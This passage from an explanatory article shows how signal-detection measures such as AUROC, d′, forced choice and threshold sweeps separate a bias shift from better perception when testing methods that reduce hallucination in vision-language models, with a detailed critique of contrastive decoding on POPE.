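| (start) | none | | 0% | 0% |
| +7 | Chair | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| +6 | Table | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| +4 | Fork | No | 50% | 25% |
| +3 | Cup | Yes | 75% | 25% |
| +2 | Spoon | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| +1 | Bottle | No | 100% | 50% |
| −1 | Dog | No | 100% | 75% |
| −4 | Bus | No | 100% | 100% |

At its actual threshold of 0, model A is in the "bottle" row. Model B's margins are all 5 lower, so its curve is the same, but a threshold of 0 puts it in the "table" row. On a graph, a model that can't tell present from absent objects follows the diagonal. A perfect model's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

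### AUROC as a ranking probability

The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.875 for both models. The hit rate is 50% over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 100% over the rest, so the area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen present object has a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counting as half. The dining room has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The order is wrong in two of them, because the absent fork has a higher margin than the cup and the spoon. The other 14 are in the right order, so AUROC is again 14/16 = 0.875. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition for a detector of hallucinated phrases, where AUROC is the chance that a hallucinated phrase gets a higher hallucination score than a factual one.

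Adding the same constant to every margin preserves their order, so it cannot change AUROC. The constant that raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE by 1.37 points therefore left its AUROC unchanged.

If the evidence for present and absent objects is normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC follows directly from d′. The difference between a random present margin and a random absent one then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

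AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

This gives 0.76 for a d′ of 1, 0.92 for 2 and 0.98 for 3. When the spreads are unequal, the formula uses the distance between the averages divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances. It can be checked against results in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) for a detector of wrong answers by text-only models. The detector's scores averaged 0.0255 for correct answers and −0.0084 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of about 0.048. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.691, and the measured value was 0.693.

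AUROC needs graded scores. Calculated from final yes/no answers alone, it equals balanced accuracy and depends on the threshold just as much. A published hit rate and false-alarm rate do, however, set limits on it:

H × (1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − F × (1 − H)

The lower limit holds because every present object that got a yes has a higher margin than every absent object that got a no. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on the random split, the range is 0.75 to 0.995, which is far too wide to compare methods.

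The lower limit can still show that two studies measured different things. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tests a method that gathers more visual evidence before answering. The method raised AUROC for all four models on all three POPE splits, and the largest gain was for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the random split, from 0.56 to 0.72. But on the harder adversarial split, the three LLaVA-NeXT versions that Neuhaus and Hein tested had hit rates of 88% to 91% and false-alarm rates of 17% to 22%. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.71. The value of 0.56 must therefore come from a different score or set-up, so it is weak evidence of how well LLaVA-NeXT's yes/no margins separate present objects from absent ones.

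### Average precision

Average precision is another summary of the same sorted list. For each object present in the image, we calculate the share of objects up to and including that point in the list that are present, then average these shares. In the dining room, the shares are 1/1 for the chair, 2/2 for the table, 3/4 for the cup and 4/5 for the spoon, so the average precision is 0.89.

Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common present objects are. Suppose we added two copies of each absent object, with the same margin, so that the test had three absent objects for every present one, like the Pascal VOC questions. AUROC would still be 0.875, but average precision would fall to 0.77. A random order would have an average precision of about 0.5 on the balanced test and 0.25 on the unbalanced one. Average precision is therefore not comparable between tests with different proportions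 of present objects.

Precision depends on how common each kind of case is, which is useful when one kind is rare. If only one object in 100 is present, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about one false alarm for every present object, so about half of the yes answers are wrong even if the model finds every present object. A ROC curve would make the same model look almost perfect. The medical study reports the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC because factual statements often far outnumber hallucinated ones.

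### Forced choice

In a forced-choice test, the model gets two photographs, one with a cup and one without, and has to pick the one with the cup. One photograph is always the right answer, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't affect the model's score.

Researchers can also run the test by asking "Is there a cup in the image?" about each photograph separately and choosing the one with the higher margin. A lean towards yes raises both margins equally, so it doesn't change the choice. If the pairs are drawn at random from the whole test, the share of correct choices is the AUROC.

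Matched pairs also cancel any bias toward yes or no that is specific to a question. For example, a model might give high margins to any question about people and low margins to any question about toasters. This lowers AUROC for the whole test, even if the model always gives the higher margin in each pair to the photograph that contains the object.

The *NaturalBench* benchmark paper (2024) suggests that such differences matter. Setting a separate threshold for each group of four image-question combinations worked much better than using one threshold for the whole test, so moving a single threshold does not remove all of the models' bias. However, the separate thresholds have an unfair advantage because the researchers chose them using the correct answers. With thresholds chosen this way, four random margins would give four correct answers one time in six, compared with one in 16 for random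 guesses.

Forced choice also helps when a yes/no verdict is too coarse. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) gave detectors a true and a false statement about the same video, differing in one detail. One detector, PAC-S, accepted 48% of the true statements and rejected 57% of the false ones, but got both right for only 7% of the pairs. It must therefore have given both statements the same verdict in about 90% of the pairs. A forced choice, which compares the two similarity scores, would show whether PAC-S tended to score the true statement higher.

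If both options appear in one prompt, the model may favor the first one or the one labelled A. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on multiple-choice questions. Reversing the options changed 30% to 45% of the answers on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, and 3.5% to 36% on the other datasets. Averaging over rotated orders reduced these changes but improved accuracy only for some model families. Scoring each option on its own avoids the order problem, but it usually lowered accuracy.

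With two options, a fixed preference for the first position cancels out if researchers show the model both orders and average the scores. They need to swap the labels too, because the model may also prefer one label. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of social bias in judgements about photographs of people, used all four combinations of order and labelling.

### Can a new threshold match the new method?

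The most useful test for a paper that proposes a new method is to sweep the unmodified model's threshold. If some threshold reaches the new method's hit rate with the same or fewer false alarms, the unmodified model could have produced the new result without better perception. If none does, a threshold shift cannot explain the gain. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

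In the dining room, a method with a hit rate of 75% and no false alarms would pass, because model A finds only 50% of the objects before its first false alarm. A method with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% would have the same accuracy as model A, 75%, but it would fail because model A can find all four objects at that false-alarm rate.

Published rates are sometimes enough to answer part of the question without the margins. *CONCOR* reports such rates for four contrastive methods on yes/no questions. AvisC changes the image tokens according to the model's attention, and instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction to the degraded input.

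| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |

AvisC raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, which moving a threshold can never do. A rise in both rates is not enough to show that a gain comes from a bias towards yes, as *CONCOR* concludes for Self-Introspective Decoding. If the two distributions have equal spreads, or the unequal ones estimated earlier for LLaVA-1.5-7B, loosening the baseline's threshold to 8.9% false alarms would give a hit rate of about 76%, less than the method's 78.3%. By the same estimate, visual contrastive decoding does worse than a threshold shift. The baseline's margins would allow a direct comparison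 in place of these estimates. They would not show whether the contrast itself caused any improvement, since *CONCOR* also found that switching on the plausibility constraint raised F1 for all four methods.

Different models can be just as hard to rank from one point each. In Neuhaus and Hein's results for the adversarial split with the original labels, Ovis2-8B had 1,290 hits and 132 false alarms, while PaliGemma2-3B had 1,195 hits and 64 false alarms. Ovis2-8B is more accurate, but PaliGemma2-3B has the higher d′ (2.55 against 2.43). Only their full curves would show whether one is better at every threshold.

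### A method that passes the sweep

Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, ran this test on models that take video and sound. In these models, one input can interfere with the other. For example, a model that recognises a violin from sound alone may become less confident when the video shows a guitar.

Their method first gives the model only the question and has it decide whether the answer requires sound, video, both, the relation between them, or neither. For a question about sound, the new yes/no margin is

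margin with sound and video + margin with sound only − margin with the question only

The last two terms measure how much the sound adds to what the model would have answered from the question alone. The method also centres the results by subtracting average scores estimated from 100 unlabelled questions.

On average, the hit rate rose from 78.8% to 84.7% and the false-alarm rate fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. The unmodified model did not reach this combination of rates at any threshold.

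The centring step mostly corrects bias. On CMM, a test of hallucinations across sound, video and language, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 87.3% to 89.2% but its AUROC only from 95.4% to 95.5%. Even without centring, the method's accuracy was well above the unmodified model's 82.2%.

AUROC also depends on which evidence the method adds. On AVHBench, another audio-visual test, Ra and colleagues added either a sound term or a video term to the same centred scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. For questions about sound, AUROC was 89.2% with the sound term and 76.9% with the video term. For questions about video, it was 84.3% with the sound term and 88.8% with the video term.

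The question-only margin is computed without sound or video, but subtracting it can still change AUROC because it differs between questions. In an ablation across three models, replacing the raw scores with differences from the question-only prediction raised AUROC on AVHBench from 82.7% to 86.1%. Some of that increase may come from removing biases tied to the wording of particular questions.

Ra and colleagues built a modality-swap test of 3,359 pairs from AVHBench. Each pair keeps the question the same but replaces the sound or the video with that of another clip. In 1,621 pairs, they replaced the evidence that the question asks about, so the right answer changed, and the model had to get both versions right. In the other 1,738, they replaced the irrelevant part, so the answer should have stayed the same. The table gives averages for three models.

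| Question about | Both answers right, before → after | Answer changed by an irrelevant swap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 28.0% → 58.3% | 26.3% → 9.2% |
| Video | 60.0% → 70.1% | 7.7% → 3.9% |

A model that always says yes would never change its answer after an irrelevant swap, but it would fail every pair in which the right answer changes. Improving on both measures is therefore good evidence that the method uses the relevant input more, although a better-placed threshold also raises paired scores. Comparing the two margins within each pair, as in a forced choice, would rule out that explanation.

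The evidence does not extend far beyond this setting. Most of the gain on CMM came from questions where sound or video misleads the model about the other. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.0% where vision dominates and from 71.5% to 88.8% where sound dominates, but only from 82.2% to 83.0% where language does. A model that takes only still images as input has no conflict between sound and video. Averages also hide some losses, such as a fall from 80.4% to 78.4% for VideoLLaMA2.1-7B on AVHBench's questions about video. Ra and colleagues did not test long descriptions, and their five types of evidence may be too few for more detailed questions.

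### What AUROC leaves out

Two models with the same AUROC can make very different errors, as models A and B do in the dining room example. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends reporting the criterion as well, since the right remedy depends on it.

*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how text-only models judge misinformation, reports both shifts in bias and gains in discrimination. Several interventions made LLaMA-3.1-8B more sceptical of both true and false claims, raising c by 0.28 to 0.33 but changing AUROC by less than 0.005. A simple warning to Gemma-2-27B raised AUROC by 0.061. All of these interventions would have seemed useful if judged only by how often the models believed false claims.

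AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, since half of the horizontal axis covers false-alarm rates above 50%. When two curves cross, the one with the larger area can have a lower hit rate at the false-alarm rates that matter in practice. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found this in language models that detect unsafe text or answers unsupported by a source. Reasoning before answering generally raised accuracy and AUROC. But with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, a safety classifier found 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. When false alarms must be rare, the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than the whole area.

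Reducing a model's errors by withholding low-confidence answers can also discard many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated this with a model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong. Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These losses occurred even though the simulated confidence scores were well calibrated. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

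### Models without logits and models that reason

Some commercial models return text but no logits. Researchers can instead ask for a confidence rating with each answer and put the ratings on a single scale, from a certain no to a certain yes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated AUROC this way for models that had to tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. The hit rate in this test was close to 100% throughout, so both d′ and c depended only on the false-alarm rate, and d′ would have made a more cautious model appear more sensitive.

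Stated confidence is a coarse measure. Chegini and colleagues compared it with token probabilities for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on safety tests. The two measures ranked examples similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. But without reasoning and at a 1% false-alarm rate, the model detected 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. On several datasets, it detected none using stated confidence, because too many examples shared the same few values for a strict threshold to separate them.

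Researchers can also ask the same question several times with random word choice switched on and use the share of yes answers as the score. Ten repetitions allow only 11 different scores, so a photograph with a 99% chance of a yes will usually score 10 out of 10, as will one with a 99.9% chance. *StylisticBias* combines repetition with its changes of order, asking each question in four versions with three random seeds and excluding unclear replies.

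For a model that reasons before it answers, the margin at the start of the reply means little. Chegini and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, added the opening of the final answer and then read the probabilities of the two possible labels. By then, the probabilities usually favored one label strongly. In one example, the probability the model gave to "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. This margin reflects a single line of reasoning, so averaging over several runs should give a better score. Combining the scores with and without reasoning helped. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B detected 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged, all at a 1% false alarm rate.

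An instruction that seems to concern only the threshold can also change how a reasoning model ranks the examples. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its hit rate at 1% false alarms on one dataset rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. A threshold shift alone would not have changed this number, because the researchers set the threshold afterwards. Reasoning also does not reliably remove answer bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten text models on moral dilemmas and separated their preference for a verdict from their preference for a word or a printed position. Asking for reasoning changed these preferences but did not eliminate them.

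### Confidence intervals and significance tests

POPE's questions are not independent, because a dark or cluttered photograph can cause several errors at once. If the correlation between answers about the same photograph were 0.1, the margin of error for an accuracy of 89% on 3,000 questions would grow from about 1.1 to 1.4 points.

A bootstrap that resamples photographs takes this into account. Each repetition draws 500 photographs at random with replacement, keeps all the questions for each one, and recalculates the difference in AUROC between the two methods. The middle 95% of the differences from many repetitions gives the confidence interval. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* resamples whole photographs 10,000 times. Both methods must use the same photographs in each repetition, and if the three splits are pooled, all 18 questions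 about a photograph must stay together.

If some questions about a photograph are used to set a threshold and others to test it, the two sets are not independent because they share an image. *Look Again Before You Abstain* notes this problem in its own POPE results and adds a stricter evaluation with one question per image.

*PARALLAX* (2026) applies two further checks to text hallucination detectors that score above 0.85 AUROC. It shuffles the correct labels, which should lower AUROC to about 0.5, and compares each detector with a baseline that uses only the surface of the text. A similar baseline for a yes/no image benchmark could use only the questions, without the images.

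Papers often use McNemar's test to compare two methods on the same questions. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether one method got more of them right than chance would explain. This tests a difference in accuracy, which may come entirely from the threshold. On POPE's random split, the tie-to-yes rule gave LLaVA-1.5-7B about 113 extra hits and 38 extra false alarms. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a difference this large about once in a billion times, even though the rule adds no information about any image.

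*MACD* (2026), a paper on contrastive decoding for video, reports a significant McNemar result (p = 0.0061) as evidence of fewer hallucinations. False alarms fell from 40% to 17%, but the hit rate also fell, from 96% to 90%. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 2.0 to 2.2, while c moved from −0.75 to −0.16. The published confidence intervals suggest a test of about 160 questions, so each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6. The reduction in false alarms is real, but the data cannot show that the model became better at telling present objects from absent ones.

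McNemar's test can come closer to answering that question if researchers first adjust the unmodified model's threshold. They can use separate photographs to set the threshold so that the model's false-alarm rate matches the new method's, then apply the test only to questions about objects that are present. A significant advantage for the new method would then mean more hits at about the same false-alarm rate.

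## Testing a gain against changes that cannot see the image

A reliable gain may not come from the part of a method that is meant to reduce hallucination. Researchers can test this by replacing that part with a change that uses no information about the image. If the replacement scores just as well, the score is no evidence that the method works as its inventors say. Researchers have mostly run these tests on contrastive decoding.

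### How contrastive decoding changes a yes/no answer

Contrastive decoding subtracts the model's scores on a degraded input from its scores on the real one, with a strength α that is usually 1. The idea comes from text generation, where researchers subtracted a weak model's scores from a stronger model's. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied it to images by adding random noise, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They argue that a model relies more on patterns learned in training when the image is degraded, so the degraded run reveals which answers come from those patterns. In their example, noise made a model more likely to call a black banana yellow or green.

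The instruction variant, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector". *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changes neither the image nor the prompt. The model processes the whole image in its first few layers and then keeps only the image tokens that received the least attention. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, most of these tokens show the background.

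For a yes/no question, only the margin matters. If m is the margin on the real input and m′ the margin on the degraded one, then

new margin = (1 + α)m − αm′ = m + α(m − m′)

The method therefore adds a single number to each margin. If this number were the same for every question, adding it would only move the threshold. To improve sensitivity, the number has to be lower for absent objects than for present ones with a similar original margin.

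An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose each margin is the sum of an image term and a prior term, which reflects what usually appears in such a scene. For a mouse that is absent from a picture of a keyboard, the image term is −1.5 and the prior term is +2.5. For a toaster that is present in a picture of a bathroom, the terms are +3 and −2. Both margins are +1, so no threshold can separate the two objects. If degrading the image removes the image term but leaves the prior term unchanged, the shifts with α = 1 are −1.5 for the mouse and +3 for the toaster. The new margins are −0.5 and +4, so both answers are right.

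Now suppose the degraded run gives a margin of −1 for every question. With α = 1, the new margin is 2m + 1, so the model answers yes whenever m is above −0.5, exactly as it would if the threshold on m were lowered from 0 to −0.5. The shift, m + 1, is still larger on average for present objects, but only because m itself is larger for them.

### Degraded inputs lean towards no

Yin and colleagues checked what LLaVA-1.5-7B answers when it gets only the degraded input. All results in the table use greedy decoding.

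| Input or method | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, yes-rate | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real input | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image only | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| Least-attended tokens only | 79.0% | 23.6% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |

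With the noise, the model's false-alarm rate on the GQA questions fell from 23.1% to 19.8%, and its hit rate fell from 84.9% to 62.8%. The noise mainly made the model miss objects it had detected before. If the noise had induced hallucinations, the model would have answered yes more often when the object was absent.

Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes", which is why both methods helped on the COCO questions and hurt on the GQA ones.

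The table pairs an accuracy of 79.0% with a yes-rate of 23.6%, which is impossible on a balanced test. A model with that yes-rate can reach an accuracy of at most 73.6%, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The other figures in the table are possible.

Yin and colleagues also give an example outside the yes/no format. When asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture, the model wrongly answered four. As the researchers added more noise to the picture, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero. With visual contrastive decoding, the model still answered four. The noise had hidden fruit, so the method had no imaginary fruit to subtract.

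### Two changes that use no information about the image

Yin and colleagues then tried two null interventions, which push the model towards yes without using the image. One adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other is the tie-to-yes rule. The table gives the average accuracy over POPE's three COCO splits, with the average yes-rate in brackets.

| Change | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
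|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% (40.7%) | 85.7% (39.7%) | 85.2% (38.6%) |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 85.6% (49.4%) | 86.8% (46.8%) | 86.4% (41.8%) |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 85.1% (45.1%) | 85.1% (44.7%) | 85.0% (40.7%) |
| Added prompt | 85.8% (41.9%) | 87.7% (48.2%) | 86.1% (43.0%) |
| Tie-to-yes rule | 86.8% (46.9%) | 87.5% (51.3%) | 86.8% (45.7%) |

The tie-to-yes rule beat both contrastive methods on every split with every model. Self-Introspective Decoding did slightly worse on average than making no change.

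The added prompt is a less clean control because the model reads it together with the question and might process the image differently. In practice, it behaved much like a lower threshold. On the random split, it raised the 13B model's hit rate from 75.4% to 85.9% and its false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 5.5%. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 5.5% would have given a hit rate of about 85%.

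The next table shows, in points, how each change affected the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on all nine sets of POPE questions. The sets are ordered by the unmodified model's yes-rate.

| Questions | Yes-rate, unmodified | Visual contrastive decoding | Self-Introspective Decoding | Added prompt | Tie-to-yes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | 39.2% | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| COCO popular | 40.4% | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
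| COCO adversarial | 42.6% | −1.7 | −1.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| A-OKVQA random | 45.1% | −1.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| GQA random | 45.5% | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A-OKVQA popular | 48.5% | −2.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| GQA popular | 50.8% | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −4.2 |
| GQA adversarial | 54.0% | −2.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| A-OKVQA adversarial | 54.9% | −3.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −3.8 |

All four changes did best where the unmodified model answered yes least often. This shared pattern is stronger evidence of a shift in answer bias than a similar score on one test. Visual contrastive decoding lost accuracy on seven of the nine sets, including every set with a yes-rate above 42%, whereas a method that removed hallucinations should help most where false alarms are common.

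### Replacing the method with one constant

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, a follow-up from July 2026, uses an even simpler control. The researchers recorded LLaVA-1.5-7B's margins for 9,000 COCO questions on both real and degraded inputs. They then replaced each method's shifts with a single constant across all questions, trying values from −6 to +6.

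The best constant, the +0.84 mentioned earlier, raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%. The best contrastive method reached only 85.89%. Adding 0.84 to the margin makes the model answer yes whenever "yes" has a probability above about 30%. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the tie-to-yes rule gave almost the same average accuracy on these questions, 86.8%.

This comparison favors the constant because the researchers chose it using the correct answers to the test questions. A single number can't overfit 9,000 questions by much, though. The bigger problem is that the researchers gave the unmodified model its best threshold but didn't tune the threshold for the contrastive methods.

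The study also includes a fairer test, which replaces each method's shifts with their own average. This needs no correct answers.

| Method | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Average shift | Accuracy with the average shift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 48.2% | 85.04% | +1.23 | 86.48% |
| Instruction | 40.0% | 85.04% | −0.25 | 84.93% |
| Self-introspective | 44.3% | 85.89% | +0.63 | 86.43% |

Applying the same shift to every question raised accuracy for the visual and self-introspective methods, but lowered it by 0.11 points, or about ten questions, for the instruction method. The instruction method made the model say yes slightly less often, so contrastive decoding does not always increase yes answers.

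The average shift doesn't exactly capture how a method changes the threshold. For example, if a method changes the margin from m to 2m + 1, the effective threshold on m is −0.5, whatever the average shift is. A better control adds the constant that gives the unmodified model the same yes-rate as the method. With the slope of 0.77 estimated earlier for this model, that control would reach about 86.6% accuracy when matched to the visual method, 86.3% for the self-introspective one and 85.0% for the instruction one. By this estimate, the visual method is clearly worse than a threshold shift, and the other two are about as good or slightly worse.

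### Does the shift depend on whether the object is there?

The researchers also looked at the shifts on only the questions that the unmodified model answered with yes, about 260 false alarms and 3,453 hits. A method that removes hallucinations should push the false alarms towards no and leave the hits unchanged.

They measured this with a selectivity AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false alarm gets a stronger push away from yes than a randomly chosen hit. A value of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to whether the object is there.

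| Method | Average shift, false alarms | Average shift, hits | False alarms pushed further towards yes | Selectivity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.523 |
| Instruction | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.639 |
| Self-introspective | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.691 |

Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the 257 false alarms further towards yes, which left those answers unchanged, so it could have corrected at most nine. It also changed other answers from no to yes. Its rates imply about 335 more false alarms than greedy decoding but only 293 more hits, so its overall accuracy fell.

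The instruction method mostly moved false alarms in the right direction, but the shift was only −0.17. The median margin for these questions was 3.16, so a shift that small rarely changes an answer.

A selectivity AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive. To rule this out, the researchers built an oracle, an artificial shift that pushes the answer towards "no" whenever a classifier trained on the model's internal states considers the object absent. The oracle reached an AUC of almost 0.89. They also mixed small amounts of a selective shift into each method's own shifts. The test detected the added shift at sizes of 0.02 to 0.17, 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' typical shifts. It would therefore have detected a strong selective effect in the visual method.

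The self-introspective method is harder to dismiss. It shifted hits towards yes by 1.5 more than it shifted false alarms. The paper discounts this difference because both shifts are positive, but a stricter threshold could cancel the shift they share and keep the difference. The paper also calls the relationship too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was a false alarm explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift. That figure is low partly because only 7% of the yes answers were false alarms. Assuming normal distributions, even a shift as selective as the oracle's would explain only about 16%.

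The 0.691 may have another cause. The shift is m − m′, so it tends to grow with m, and hits usually have higher margins than false alarms. A method that only stretched the existing margins would therefore also score above 0.5.

The published averages suggest that this kind of stretching occurs. For the visual method, the average shift was +1.23 over all questions but about +3.6 over those answered yes, so it must have been about −0.4 over those answered no. For the self-introspective method, the averages are about +3.0 for yes answers and −1.0 for no answers. The shift therefore depends strongly on the model's original answer, although the paper describes it as a uniform translation of the margin. Comparing the AUROC of the new margins with that of the original margins, over all 9,000 questions, would show whether the shifts add any information.

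### Following the shift through the layers

The researchers also traced the shift through the model's 32 layers. They applied the model's final step, which turns internal states into word scores, to the states after each layer to get a yes/no margin for each one. They also trained probes to detect whether the object was present and whether the model would give a false alarm.

The presence probe reached an AUC of 0.958 at layer 8, and the false-alarm probe reached 0.970 at layer 12. Up to layer 12, the visual method's average shift on false alarms was only 0.19. It peaked at 17.88 at layer 19, then fell to 3.32 in later layers. The information needed to correct the errors was therefore available well before the degraded input had much effect on the margin. According to the paper, the delay alone proves little, because a late shift can still use information from earlier layers.

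More importantly, the degraded runs still contain information about the object. Probes on their internal states detected it with an AUC of 0.777 for the noisy image, 0.799 for the least-attended tokens and 0.940 for the misleading instruction. Subtracting each degraded run from the original cancels much of this signal. The instruction method leaves the image intact, so it has little difference between the two runs to use.

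The probe scores may be too high. Each question about a present object occurs three times among the 9,000, once per split, and if copies end up in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by memorising them. Some of the false alarms may not be hallucinations. The label check by Neuhaus and Hein implies that the object is in the image for about 75 of the 4,500 questions about objects labelled absent, and that about 195 more are ambiguous. The model probably said yes to many of these, which would lower every selectivity AUC.

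This part of the study also covers only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023, and only POPE's COCO questions. Newer models may react differently to a degraded image.

### What a matching score proves

When a null intervention matches a method's score, the score is no longer evidence for the method's explanation. The method may still work differently, though. Suppose both raise the number of right answers by 60. One might turn 60 misses into hits, while the other turns 30 misses into hits and removes 30 false alarms. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual answers, or at least the hit and false-alarm rates. Yin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from similar scores that the gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucination, although their other results do show a one-sided shift towards yes.

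The papers that introduced these methods contain evidence on both sides. In Leng and colleagues' greedy-decoding comparison for LLaVA-1.5 on the random split, accuracy rose from 87.10% to 88.49%. Recall rose from 76.29% to 84.56%, but precision fell from 97.33% to 91.78%, so the false-alarm rate rose from about 2.1% to 7.6%. These results agree closely with the later critique.

The results for InstructBLIP look different. On the random split, the hit rate stayed at about 79% while the false-alarm rate fell from 17.8% to 10.3%, which a push towards yes can't produce. However, these results use sampling, so the plausibility constraint may account for part of the gain. The paper also gives identical contrastive results for the 7B and 13B versions of InstructBLIP, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error. False alarms fell without a drop in hits whichever version's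 baseline is used. This model would be worth testing with greedy decoding and a matched threshold.

Huo and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism in 2024. They noticed that noise and misleading instructions hardly harmed the model's yes/no answers, and that both earlier methods scored below greedy decoding on the random split. They report the accuracies below for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The hit rates are calculated from accuracy and F1.

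| Method | Random, accuracy | Random, hit rate | Adversarial, accuracy | Adversarial, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 87% | 79.3% | 88% |
| Visual | 87.8% | 89% | 80.9% | 81% |
| Instruction | 87.9% | 90% | 80.2% | 86% |
| Self-introspective | 89.3% | 91% | 83.3% | 79% |

The visual method now hurts on the random split and helps on the adversarial one, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found on COCO. The baseline also differs, answering yes to about 58% of the adversarial questions, so a push towards no would help here. Moving its threshold could raise its accuracy to between 80% and 82%, which could account for the results of the visual and instruction methods but not the 83.3% of Self-Introspective Decoding.

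The figures for Self-Introspective Decoding are inconsistent, so that result is not yet good evidence for the method. The two splits share their questions about present objects, so the hit rate should be nearly the same on both. It is for the unmodified model, but for Self-Introspective Decoding it drops from 91% to 79%. The two accuracies probably come from different settings, and the result needs repeating.

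*CONCOR* offers the strongest evidence against the claim that contrastive decoding carries no useful signal. In its main test, the model picks which of five objects is present in each of 2,000 COCO images, rather than answering yes or no. The table shows how often the contrastive shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B favored the present object over the average of the four absent ones.

| Method | Shift favors the real object | Accuracy |
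|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.1% |
| Visual | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| Instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| Self-introspective | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% |

For the visual method, this agrees with the critics, but the other three methods usually favored the real object. Here too, stretching could explain part of the result. If the degraded run scored all the options equally, the shift would favor the option the model already scored highest, which is usually the right object. Wider gaps between the options' scores also raise accuracy when the model samples its answers, as *CONCOR* appears to do. The matching null intervention would multiply all the original scores by a constant. With greedy decoding, that would change no answers, so stretching could not explain any gain that remained.

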